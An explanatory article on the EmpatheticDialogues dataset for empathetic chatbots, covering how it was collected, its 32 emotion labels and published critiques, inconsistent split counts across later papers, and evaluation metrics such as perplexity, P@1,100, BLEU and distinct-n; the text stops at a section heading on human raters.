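# EmpatheticDialogues and the benchmarking of empathetic response generation

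## Empathy, emotion and dialogue models: the background

EmpatheticDialogues is a collection of about 25,000 short English conversations in which one person, the Speaker, describes an emotional experience and another, the Listener, answers. Hannah Rashkin, Eric Michael Smith, Margaret Li and Y-Lan Boureau, of the University of Washington and Facebook AI Research, introduced it in the November 2018 preprint *I Know the Feeling*. They meant it for both training and testing chatbots, which take the Listener's part when tested. By the time Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang (2022) reviewed the field in *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, most studies of empathetic chatbots centred on this dataset.

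Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2019) illustrate the task with a single exchange in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. A Speaker writes, "I finally got promoted today at work." One possible reply, "Why would anyone promote you?", is fluent and on topic, so a judge who looked only for relevance would find little wrong with it. The other reply, "Congrats! That's great!", has almost no content, but it acknowledges the Speaker's unstated pride. Rashkin and colleagues use the term "empathetic responding" for understanding and acknowledging such implied feelings.

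The EmpatheticDialogues paper presents empathetic responding as useful beyond casual chat. People also drift into ordinary conversation while trying to get something done, and studies of doctors, teachers and others link a caring manner with better results. Much of that evidence concerns people talking to people. Extending it to chatbots relies on the further finding that people often treat machines socially, so a similar benefit is reasonable to expect but not established.

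### What counts as empathy

Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang define an emotion as a reaction, such as joy or fear, that a person feels toward an event, a person or an object. Sentiment is a coarser category, an attitude that is positive, negative or neutral. The promotion story expresses the emotion of pride and a positive sentiment. The difference matters for replies because loneliness and fury are both negative but call for different answers.

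Empathy is harder to define. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang cite a summary by the psychologist Benjamin Cuff and his colleagues that drew on about 43 definitions. Most work on chatbots divides empathy into two kinds: affective empathy, which is feeling what someone else feels, and cognitive empathy, which is understanding that person's situation and point of view. A friend who hears about the promotion may feel happy too (affective) and may also see that the news is a relief after years of waiting (cognitive). Some psychologists add a third kind, compassionate empathy, which means sensing what the other person needs and acting on it.

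A transcript contains only words, so researchers who work with text mostly study expressed empathy. The most widely used scheme for it is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales from face-to-face therapy to written peer support. Annotators score a reply on three mechanisms, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 for no, weak or strong communication. An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. An interpretation shows an understanding of the other person's feelings or experiences. An exploration asks about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. The examples below all answer the same message, from someone about to have an anxiety attack.

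| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply earns a 2 by being specific. One that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on every measure, however useful it is. So "Congrats! That's great!" would probably count only as a weak emotional reaction. Later in the same conversation, the Listener says "you should be proud", which comes closer to an interpretation because it names the feeling.

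Sharma and colleagues asked trained workers to annotate 10,143 pairs of messages and replies from the support network TalkLife and from mental health forums on Reddit, then built a classifier that assigns the levels automatically, with about 80% accuracy on that material. The human replies set a low baseline for cognitive empathy. Of 7,062 replies on TalkLife, nearly half contained some emotional reaction, but 5,533 contained no interpretation and 5,137 no exploration. Sharma and colleagues also caution that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives.

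EmpatheticDialogues fits this scheme only loosely. Each conversation has an emotion label, such as "proud" or "afraid", which records what the Speaker felt but not how the Listener responded. Sharma and colleagues accordingly describe the dataset as grounding conversations in emotion and leaving the communication of empathy implicit. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) sorted 18 language tasks by how directly the labels measure empathy, and put predicting these emotion labels in the "empathy-adjacent" group. EPITOME's three tasks also fell outside the group with the most direct labels, because outside annotators reduce each mechanism to none, weak or strong. In their experiments, models first trained on a task with direct empathy labels more often improved on other empathy tasks.

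### How a dialogue model of 2018 produced a reply

Older chatbots relied on handwritten rules and kept to narrow subjects such as booking a flight. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) replaced the rules with neural networks, training one on helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles. Each network learned to predict the next utterance (the reply) from the conversation so far (the context). Most dialogue research in 2018 still used this approach.

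A model can get from context to reply in two ways. A generative model writes the reply word by word. A retrieval model picks it from a stored list of candidates, which are usually things people once wrote. Rashkin and colleagues built both. In their retrieval model, one part of the network (an encoder) turns the context x into a list of numbers, the vector hₓ, and a second encoder turns each candidate y into a vector h_y. The model then chooses the candidate with the largest dot product:

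y* = argmax hₓ · h_y

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a high value means that the context and candidate match. Retrieved replies tend to be fluent because a person wrote them, but the model can only choose from its list. A generative model can produce new replies, but they may not be fluent.

Both kinds of model used the Transformer, a network design from 2017. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which recomputes each vector as a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on how well pairs of vectors match. The vector for "promoted" can then include information from "finally", which implies a long wait. A retrieval model needs only encoders, while a generative model adds a decoder, which attends to the encoded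 context and the words already written, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The basic models in the 2019 paper had four layers and about 85 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

Training means changing the parameters so that the reply a human actually gave becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood. For a context x and a human reply y made up of words y₁, y₂, … it is

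L = −log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

If the model gives "Congrats" a probability of 0.5 where the Listener wrote "Congrats", that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The retrieval model minimises the same quantity, but over whole replies. There the probability of the true reply is

p(y | x) = exp(hₓ · h_y) / Σ exp(hₓ · h_y′)

where the sum runs over all the replies in the current batch of training examples. With a batch of 512, the other 511 replies serve as the wrong answers.

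Vinyals and Le acknowledged at the start that this objective has an obvious weakness, because people don't talk in order to predict the next step, and their aims are usually longer-term. Most messages also have more than one good reply, which *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018), a survey of the field, identifies as a difficulty for evaluation. For example, "Well done!" and "How long had you been waiting?" would both suit the promotion story, but the loss rewards only the reply the Listener actually wrote.

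Learning to converse this way takes far more examples than anyone can pay people to write. The usual remedy was to pretrain a model on a huge, rough collection of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small collection of the right kind. In *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) show how much this can help. They pretrained a model on data from a collection of 1.7 billion Reddit comments, treating each comment as context and the next as the reply. They fine-tuned it on Persona-Chat, a set of 10,907 dialogues from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, for which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of workers to chat in the character of a short written profile.

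The test was to pick the true Persona-Chat reply out of 20. A model trained only on Persona-Chat was right 42.1% of the time, one trained only on Reddit 25.6%, and one pretrained on Reddit and then fine-tuned on Persona-Chat 60.7%. But fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy at picking the true Reddit reply out of 100 from 74.4% to 65.5%.

Rashkin and colleagues took the same approach, apparently with the same Reddit dump (they count 1.7 billion "conversations", where Mazaré and colleagues count comments). Pretraining their basic generative model took two days on 32 graphics processors, and fine-tuning it on EmpatheticDialogues took one more hour on a single processor. A small dataset could therefore change a large model's behaviour with little extra computation, which is much of the reason for building such a dataset.

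Fine-tuning can also teach a model two things at once. In multitask training, researchers add a second loss to the first. Rashkin and colleagues attached a small extra layer to the context encoder, had it guess the emotion label e from the context, and averaged the two losses:

L = ½ [ −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x) ]

The reasoning is that if a good reply depends on what the Speaker feels, training the encoder to represent that feeling should improve the replies. The emotion label is used only during training. When the model replies to a new Speaker, its only input is the conversation.

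### What the data lacked

Only that optional second term in the training objective refers to feelings. A model can otherwise learn how to respond to them only from its training examples, which were poor in 2018.

Reddit supplied a large volume of conversation, but its users write in public for an audience of unknown size. Rashkin and colleagues cited research in which people shared more intense and more negative emotions through private channels. They also suspected that a model might pick up the aggressive and callous tone of some internet discussion. Persona-Chat consisted of conversations between two people, but these were about personal facts such as "I am from New York." A model could learn from them to describe itself consistently without learning much about the other person.

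DailyDialog, by Li, Su and colleagues (2017), was the dataset that came closest. It holds 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners practise everyday English, and conversations about ordering in a restaurant or asking for directions give a listener little emotion to respond to. Three experts labelled every utterance with one of six emotions or a leftover category. Judging by the label counts, the dataset is not rich in emotion, although Li and colleagues presented it that way. About 83% of the utterances fall in the leftover category and 12.5% are labelled happy. Anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise share the remaining 4,422 of 102,879 utterances, or 4.3% (Rashkin and colleagues round this to about 5%), and only 74 are labelled fear. Li and colleagues also looked for dialogues that begin with a negative emotion and turn to a positive one, which is roughly what successful comforting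 would look like, and found 113.

Emotional chatbots already existed, but they solved a different problem. *Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to estimate P(Y | X, e), the probability of a reply Y given a message X and the reply's emotion e, which someone has to specify. When a user complains of the worst day ever, late because of traffic, the model replies "I am always here to support you" if the emotion is set to "like", and "The traffic is too bad!" if it is set to "angry". Zhou and colleagues chose this design because no single emotion is the correct one. A friend may respond to a sad story with sympathy, a stranger with irritation and an enemy with pleasure. They left the choice of emotion to future work, but that choice is the main task for a chatbot that is supposed to be empathetic.

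To get around the shortage of labelled data, Zhou and Wang (2017) collected about 660,000 pairs of Twitter messages and replies for *MojiTalk*. Each reply contained one of 64 common emojis, which served as its label. The model again received the target emoji along with the message. A separate classifier's top prediction matched the target emoji for 42.1% of the best model's replies. A high score shows control over tone, but not that the tone is appropriate, since a cheerful reply to news of a bereavement would count as correct if the target emoji was cheerful.

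Rashkin and colleagues built EmpatheticDialogues because they knew of no benchmark that tested whether a chatbot could work out a person's feelings from the conversation alone and answer accordingly. The result they emphasized changed as they revised the paper. In the abstract of the preprint, posted on 1 November 2018 as "I Know the Feeling: Learning to Converse with Empathy", they credited the gain in perceived empathy to models that explicitly used emotion predictions. In the retitled version, which appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence in the summer of 2019, the main result was that models using the dataset were perceived as more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversation.

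## How the conversations were collected and what they contain

Rashkin and colleagues lacked a source of private conversations about feelings, so they paid 810 workers in the United States to have them. They recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and connected them in pairs with ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue research software. According to the appendix to *I Know the Feeling*, the job consisted of a short piece of writing and two chats.

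Each worker first saw three emotion labels, chose one and described a time when they had felt that way. Descriptions were supposed to be one to three sentences long, and they averaged 19.8 words. A worker who chose "afraid" wrote, "I've been hearing noises around the house at night."

The two workers then had two chats, each acting as the Speaker for their own situation and the Listener for the other's. The Speaker opened by telling the story, and each chat was meant to run for four to eight utterances. Neither worker could see the other's emotion label or situation description. The Listener was instructed to be empathetic, but could only learn what had happened and how the Speaker felt about it from the Speaker's messages. A tested model also has only these messages to work from.

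In the first rounds, workers tended to pick feelings that are easy to write about, such as surprise. Rashkin and colleagues then controlled which three labels each person saw. New workers saw the three labels chosen least often so far. Returning workers saw labels they had not yet used or, if they had used nearly all of them, the three least chosen overall. Some people therefore wrote about feelings they would not have picked themselves. Rashkin and colleagues accepted this because a model needs examples of less frequent feelings to learn to handle them.

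The work was spread very unevenly. The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, which fits a count that credits each conversation to both participants (2 × 24,850 / 810 ≈ 61). The less active half of the workers, 405 people, filled at most 3,240 of the 49,700 places, so the more active half filled over 93%. Roughly the first 10,000 conversations had no limit per worker. After that, Rashkin and colleagues restricted the most active workers to 100 conversations each. They also read random samples of those workers' conversations to check the quality. Even so, a model trained on this dataset learns mostly from conversations written by a few hundred Americans.

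### The 32 emotion labels

Rashkin and colleagues built their list of labels by merging those of earlier studies. They name five sources: a cross-cultural study of seven emotions, a set of labelled newspaper headlines, a brain-imaging study, DailyDialog, and a set of tweets labelled by their hashtags. In *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, Debnath and Conlan (2023) compared the labels with those in these sources and found seven that appear in none of them. The table below groups the labels by the lists that Debnath and Conlan reproduce and gives each group's total share of situations.

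| Where the label appears | Labels | Share of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-imaging study (Skerry and Saxe, 2015) | annoyed, apprehensive, content, devastated, disappointed, disgusted, embarrassed, excited, furious, grateful, guilty, hopeful, impressed, jealous, joyful, lonely, nostalgic, proud, surprised, terrified | 64.9% |
| Only in the shorter lists of basic emotions | afraid, angry, ashamed, sad | 12.7% |
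| In none, according to Debnath and Conlan | anticipating, caring, confident, faithful, prepared, sentimental, trusting | 19.4% |
| In none, but not among their seven | anxious | 3.1% |

Debnath and Conlan may have left out "anxious" because they considered it a form of fear. But "anticipating" and "trusting" correspond to two of psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, and Rashkin and colleagues cite Plutchik elsewhere in their paper. The number of labels without a visible source is therefore between five and eight, depending on how strictly one counts.

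The missing citation matters less than Debnath and Conlan's other point, that some of the labels may not clearly name emotions. Other researchers have treated anticipation and preparedness as states that interact with emotion but differ from it. The seven labels cover about 4,800 conversations, so this is a real problem for anyone who uses the dataset to study emotion. It is a smaller problem for a chatbot, because someone who feels prepared for an exam may still want a friend to acknowledge it, even if psychologists wouldn't call the feeling an emotion.

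The balancing mostly worked. An even split would give each label 3.1% of the situations. The actual shares range from 5.15% for "surprised" to 1.92% for "faithful", with the other 30 labels between 2.45% and 3.77%. Sixteen of the labels are clearly unpleasant and together account for 49.5% of the situations, so a Listener has to celebrate about as often as console. EmpatheticDialogues has about 1,580 conversations labelled "afraid" or "terrified", whereas DailyDialog had only 74 utterances labelled as fear.

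Those two labels also show the set's main weakness, which is that its labels overlap. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" differ mostly in strength, and a Speaker may feel several things at once. The conversation about noises in the house is labelled "afraid", but the Speaker says that not knowing the cause is "making me anxious". A model that answered "anxious" would be marked wrong even though it matched the Speaker's own words.

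Debnath and Conlan acknowledge Rashkin and colleagues' reply that each label was meant to be strongly related to the situation without ruling out other emotions, and that researchers who want coarser categories can merge similar labels such as "afraid" and "terrified". Merging removes the overlap but makes the labels less evenly distributed. A single label for anger would cover about 10% of the situations, five times as many as "faithful". Later systems have generally kept all 32 labels.

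Debnath and Conlan also object that nobody checked whether the descriptions matched their labels. The collection procedure had no step to test whether another person reading a description would recognise the intended emotion, or whether the two workers would respond to the same one. But the Speaker chose the label first and then wrote about their own experience, so a reader's disagreement does not by itself show that the label is wrong. It remains unclear how much of the feeling comes across in the text, but some of it does, since the best classifier in the original paper picked the right label from the description 48% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

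### How often the Speaker names the feeling

The Listener's task becomes much easier if the Speaker simply says "I was proud". To see how often this happens, Debnath and Conlan compared every word in 19,306 situation descriptions from the training data with the description's emotion label. They used GloVe, a method that represents each word as a vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and measured the similarity of two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

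cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The label itself appeared in 1,015 descriptions (5.3%), and 2,192 descriptions (11.4%) contained at least one word that scored 0.7 or more. The second figure should include the first, because identical words score 1 and because Debnath and Conlan, in their conclusion, treat the 11% as covering both labels and synonyms. Near matches alone would then account for about 6%. Some of these may not be synonyms, since GloVe can also give similar vectors to words with opposite meanings if people use them in similar contexts.

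From these counts, Debnath and Conlan infer that about 5% of the participants learned the label directly and about 11% learned it at least indirectly. This inference relies on their mistaken claim that both workers received the situation description and then discussed it. According to the original paper, the Speaker had written the description, and the Listener saw only the Speaker's messages.

An opening message often repeats the description, but not always word for word. One Speaker wrote in the description, "I was proud when my brother finished college", and used "proud" again in the chat. Another wrote that a favourite meal "makes me happy", then opened the conversation without the word "happy". Debnath and Conlan quote two opening messages that name the feeling, one with "sentimental" and one with "scared", so this does happen. How often it happens in the conversations is unknown, and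 counting the Speakers' first messages that name the feeling would have measured this better.

The effect on the benchmark is probably modest. Even if Speakers repeated all of these words to the Listener, nearly nine in ten descriptions would still contain no close match to the label. When Rashkin and colleagues removed the descriptions that contained the label, their best classifier's accuracy fell only from 48% to 45%. People also name their feelings in ordinary conversation, so it would be strange if they never did so in the dataset.

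### What the Speakers and Listeners wrote

The appendix to the original paper reproduces ten conversations drawn at random from the training data. The least impressive is about a favourite meal and has the label "content". The Speaker opens with "i am at my best when i have my favorite meal", and the Listener writes only "nice". The Speaker adds, "i love enchiladas", and the Listener asks, "really?" The Speaker confirms it, and the conversation ends. Neither of the Listener's one-word replies shows much understanding of contentment, but both are reference replies, which a model learns to imitate.

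In another of the ten, labelled "apprehensive", the Speaker has to make "a dreadful phone call tomorrow". The Listener asks what it is about and learns that the Speaker is late with the rent and has an unfriendly landlord. The Listener answers, "I've been there done that too many times", which briefly shows the Speaker that someone knows what the situation is like. The Listener in the conversation about noises at night does more, calling the noises scary, asking what they might be and wishing to help.

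None of the ten Listeners in the sample is hostile, but several give friendly replies that ask for a fact and don't address the Speaker's feeling. When a Speaker is proud of a brother who has finished college, the Listener says to congratulate him and asks what he studied. When another Speaker's brother has just frightened them, the Listener asks, "lol is he younger or older?"

Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, describe almost all of the dialogues as empathetic and chose the dataset partly for that reason. That description seems reasonable if empathy means being pleasant and interested, but generous if it means acknowledging what the Speaker feels. Ten conversations are too few to estimate how common the enchilada type is, but finding it in such a small random sample suggests that it is not rare.

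The conversations are short, averaging 4.31 utterances of 15.2 words each. Welivita and Pu found that about 77% of the dialogues have no more than four utterances and only 1.4% reach the maximum of eight. Three have just one, which the rules did not allow. Debnath and Conlan complain that the original paper gives no reason for the upper limit, but the lower limit evidently mattered more, since most pairs stopped as soon as they were allowed to.

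Debnath and Conlan compared the dataset with DailyDialog and Persona-Chat. In the table below, "opener" means the person who starts the conversation. In EmpatheticDialogues, this is always the Speaker.

| | EmpatheticDialogues | DailyDialog | Persona-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 25,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Words per utterance | 15.2 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
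| Words per utterance, opener | 18.8 | 15.0 | 11.9 |
| Words per utterance, other person | 11.6 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Opener's sentences per sentence by the other person | 1.69 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The lengths reported for EmpatheticDialogues agree with other sources. The Speaker and Listener averages of 18.8 and 11.6 words have a midpoint of 15.2, the figure in the original paper, and Welivita and Pu found a similar Speaker average of 17.88. Some of Debnath and Conlan's figures are inconsistent. Their text gives the sentence ratio as 1.9 and calls the Speaker twice as involved, but their table has 1.69, which is closer to the word ratio (18.8 / 11.6 ≈ 1.62). They also report 21.5 sentences per Persona-Chat conversation and 1.85 per turn, which implies nearly 12 turns, not 7.4. EmpatheticDialogues is clearly the shortest of the three, but the exact gap is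 uncertain.

Lexical diversity compares the number of different words with the total number of words, on a logarithmic scale. The higher value for EmpatheticDialogues could mean a richer vocabulary, but spelling mistakes also raise it, because each misspelling counts as a different word. The sample conversations include "sensativity" and "anmails", while Debnath and Conlan say that spelling was corrected in DailyDialog.

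Debnath and Conlan take the gap between 18.8 and 11.6 words as a sign that the two people do not share responsibility for the conversation equally. That is true, but it follows from the task, in which only one person has a story to tell, and a good listener may well say less. The more practical concern is that a model trained on this data always plays the Listener, so it learns mostly from replies of about a dozen words, with only two or so per conversation. Replies that short can express sympathy or ask a question, but they leave little room for a careful account of what the Speaker might be going through.

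### Is the dataset more empathetic than small talk?

Debnath and Conlan conclude that the dataset shows empathy only toward "a single retrospective incident" with one unchanging emotion. "Retrospective" is wrong for part of the data. The call to the landlord is tomorrow, another Speaker is looking forward to a trip to Texas, and labels such as "hopeful" and "anticipating" naturally concern the future. The rest of the criticism is fair, because each conversation has one label, fixed before anyone speaks, and a feeling has little time to change in four utterances. A model trained on these conversations cannot learn much about noticing when its first attempt at comfort has failed.

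They go further and propose the Incidental Empathy Hypothesis, which holds that established small-talk datasets are just as empathetic as datasets designed to be empathetic. They argue in part that no method exists for confirming that an exchange is empathetic, so nobody can show that EmpatheticDialogues contains something the others lack. They discount the high human ratings of models trained on it because raters saw only single replies. They add that natural conversation involves empathy, since people can hardly get to know each other without it.

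The claim about methods is too strong. EPITOME had been available for three years, and researchers could have used it to score samples from all three datasets, which would have given an imperfect but informative comparison. The appeal to natural conversation is also weak, because one dataset consists of language-learning material and another of conversations between paid workers playing characters.

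The hypothesis may still be true. One Listener answered "nice" despite being instructed to be empathetic, and a Persona-Chat worker may have been kinder without any instruction. But counts of turns, words and sentences cannot test it, and Debnath and Conlan do not measure empathy in any of the three datasets. Their narrower conclusion, that EmpatheticDialogues covers only one of many kinds of empathetic exchange, is much better supported.

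### Splits, files and conflicting counts

Rashkin and colleagues divided the 24,850 conversations into 19,533 for training, 2,770 for validation (used to decide when to stop training) and 2,547 for testing. Because a worker might tell the same story twice, they put all the conversations with a given Speaker in the same part, so that a repeated story would not appear in both training and testing. The rule does not cover Listeners, so one person's writing may still appear in both, and a model may have already learned the style of some of the people whose replies it has to match.

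Facebook released the data and code under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) that lets others copy and adapt them, with credit, for non-commercial purposes. The data files have one row per utterance. The column names can be misleading because "context" holds the emotion label and "prompt" holds the situation description, while the preceding dialogue is in the rows above.

Later papers often report different totals for what seems to be the same dataset. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a system called KEMP, reports a common set of figures. *EmpDG* (2019) and *Think Twice* (2023), which present two other systems, each report different totals.

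| | Training | Validation | Test | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 19,533 | 2,770 | 2,547 | Conversations |
| KEMP | 17,802 | 2,628 | 2,494 | "Dialogues" |
| *EmpDG* | 20,724 | 2,972 | 2,713 | Dialogues, with the message after the reply set aside |
| *Think Twice* | 18,383 | 2,810 | 3,320 | Pieces of four rounds |

Some of the variation comes from what people count. A conversation of four utterances contains two Listener replies, which give a model two examples, or three if it also learns to predict the Speaker's second message. Facebook's code for retrieval models trains on all three and tests on the Listener's two. EmpDG treats the Speaker's next message as feedback on the reply, so it can use only replies that are followed by another message. A conversation of four utterances has one such reply and a conversation of six has two, which would explain how EmpDG's training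 total can exceed 19,533.

*Think Twice* cuts conversations into pieces of equal length. Its test set is 30% larger than the original and its training set is 6% smaller. Cutting alone should not cause this, so some conversations have probably moved from one set to another. If so, the rule that kept each Speaker's stories in the same set may no longer hold.

The KEMP figures are harder to explain, because Li, Li and colleagues give no reason for the missing 1,926 conversations. Their contexts average 2.1 utterances, which is about what one would expect if they used every Listener reply, since a four-utterance conversation has one reply with a single utterance before it and one with three. The 17,802 "dialogues" are therefore probably whole conversations, which would mean that about 9% of the training conversations are missing.

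Some of the loss may come from misreading the files. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, the user DrMatters reported that utterances were missing from the site's copy and traced the problem to unmatched quotation marks. In the example, a Speaker opens with a quotation mark before "I am so proud about myself" and never closes it, so standard software for reading such tables fails to separate the rows correctly. Another user, Estwld, reported in *This dataset does not match the original dataset* that some data also had the wrong labels, and posted a complete copy. Facebook's code avoids the problem by ignoring quotation marks and splitting each line at the commas. This works because every comma inside a message is replaced with a marker in the files.

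Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "empathetic_dialogues"* lists 76,673 training utterances. At an average of 4.31 per conversation, there should be about 84,200, so roughly 9% are missing, the same proportion as in KEMP's training data. Hugging Face's validation and test data are almost complete by this estimate, while KEMP's are short by 5% and 2%, respectively. Faulty parsing may have contributed to KEMP's lower counts, but it does not explain all of them.

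Researchers also reuse each other's preparation scripts. *Constructing Emotion Consensus and Utilizing Unpaired Data for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2021), for example, used a script that Lin and colleagues had released two years earlier for another system. If a script drops or alters conversations, those changes carry over to later papers that use it. Two papers that report results on the EmpatheticDialogues test set may therefore have tested their models on somewhat different conversations.

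## How the benchmark scores a model

The model being tested plays the Listener in existing conversations. Wherever the human Listener replied, the model writes its own reply using only the preceding dialogue, without the emotion label or the situation description. Rashkin and colleagues limited this context to the four previous utterances. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) counts 5,255 Listener replies in the test set.

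The next context contains the human Listener's reply instead of the model's, so a clumsy answer from the model doesn't affect later turns.

### Predicting the reference reply

A generative model gives every word of the reference reply a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

N is the total number of words in the reference replies. In the promotion story, the Listener's reply was "Congrats! That's great!", which is three words without the punctuation. If a model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the average negative logarithm is 2.30 and the perplexity is exp(2.30) = 10. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

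A low perplexity means that the model is good at predicting what these particular Listeners write. It is of little use for judging the replies the model would write itself, because the calculation doesn't use them. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose a second model gives the same reply the same total probability, 0.001, but splits it into six pieces instead of three. Its perplexity is 3.2, although it predicted the reply no better. So perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text in the same way.

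Retrieval models have no perplexity, since they don't assign probabilities to words. For them, Rashkin and colleagues used P@1,100, the share of contexts for which the model ranks the true reply first among 100 candidates from the test set:

P@1,100 = (contexts with the true reply ranked first) / (all contexts)

Random guessing would score 1%. Suppose a model gives the Listener's actual reply, "Congrats! That's great!", a dot product of 7.1 and gives "Wow, that's amazing news!", a Listener's reply from another conversation, 7.4. The model fails on this context, even though the Speaker would probably have been just as pleased with its choice.

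Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave people an easier version of this test, with one true reply and four random ones. Paid workers found the true reply 66% of the time in film dialogue and 74% on Twitter, where guessing would give 20%. Lowe and colleagues suspect film dialogue was harder because its lines are often short and generic. Many Listener replies are also short and generic, and a good alternative is much more likely to turn up among 99 wrong candidates than among four. If one random reply in a hundred suited the context as well as the true one, a perfect judge who guessed among the equally good replies would average about 63%. Rashkin and colleagues report no human score on P@1,100, so nobody can tell how close a model is to the best score achievable in practice.

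The true reply is on the list of candidates only for P@1,100. For the other measures, a retrieval model picks from replies in its training data, which may include nothing suitable. P@1,100 can therefore show that a model picks out a matching reply when one is listed, but not that its training data contains one.

### BLEU: overlap with the reference reply

BLEU applies to both kinds of model. It comes from machine translation, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain its central idea as closeness to a professional human translation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of n-grams in the model's replies that also occur in the matching reference replies, where a repeated n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference. BLEU-N combines the precisions up to length N:

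BLEU-N = 100 × min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The model's replies have length c and the reference replies have length r. The middle factor penalises short replies. Without it, the single word "Congrats" would score a perfect 100 on BLEU-1 against "Congrats! That's great!", instead of 100 × exp(1 − 3/1) = 13.5.

The table below scores two invented answers to the promotion story against the same reference reply, again without punctuation.

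| Model's reply | p₁ | p₂ | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well done, you must be so proud" | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "That's great, but why would anyone promote you?" | 2/8 | 1/7 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |

The kind reply scores 0 and the insult scores 11. If punctuation marks counted as words, ending the kind reply with an exclamation mark would raise its average to 2.8.

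A zero on one reply does not ruin a model's result. Facebook's *retrieval_eval_bleu.py*, which scored the retrieval models, pools the counts over the whole test set before calculating BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. Rashkin and colleagues report the average of the four.

In translation, such accidents apparently even out over large samples, since Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU correlated with human judgements at 0.96 to 0.99 for Chinese and Arabic texts. The correlations for dialogue are much lower. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, found a correlation of 0.36 between BLEU-2 and human judgements of replies on Twitter, and no significant correlation for any version of BLEU on technical support chats. The scores from two randomly chosen halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95. Twitter replies close to the reference in length also had a clearly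 higher BLEU-1 than the others, but almost the same human score.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Papineni and colleagues compared the overall scores of about five translators, two of them human, so the differences in quality were large and much of the noise had averaged out, whereas Liu, Lowe and colleagues compared individual replies. BLEU may therefore rank whole chatbots better than 0.36 suggests, but these results don't establish that. In *MoEL*, an early successor to the original models, Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) cited the dialogue results and reported BLEU "only as a reference".

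### Distinct-n: variety

Lin and colleagues also repeat the common complaint that models trained only to predict the reference reply fall back on generic phrases such as "I am sorry". None of the measures above detects this directly, so later papers added distinct-n, which *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces to work from 2016. Of the 12 later systems for EmpatheticDialogues in Lee and colleagues' survey, eight reported distinct-n and none reported P@1,100.

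distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

Suppose a model answers three Speakers with "I'm sorry to hear that", "I'm sorry to hear that" and "That's great". The replies contain 12 words, 7 of them different, so distinct-1 is 7/12 = 0.58. They contain 9 two-word sequences, 5 of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/9 = 0.56. Lee and colleagues instead divide by the number of words, which would make distinct-2 5/12 = 0.42. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

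Length causes another problem. Words such as "I" and "that" keep coming back, so the ratio falls as a model writes more, even if its replies are just as varied. Liu, Sabour and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different words, U, by the number one would expect in T random draws from a vocabulary of V words:

EAD = U / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T] )

If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 should include about 952 different words, but a sample of 50,000 should include only about 9,933. The simple ratio of different words to total words therefore falls as the sample grows. Researchers still use both this ratio and a version corrected for length. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the corrected version, and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses the simple ratio.

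Neither version shows whether the variety is any use to the Speaker. A model that strung together random words would do very well.

### What the human raters were asked

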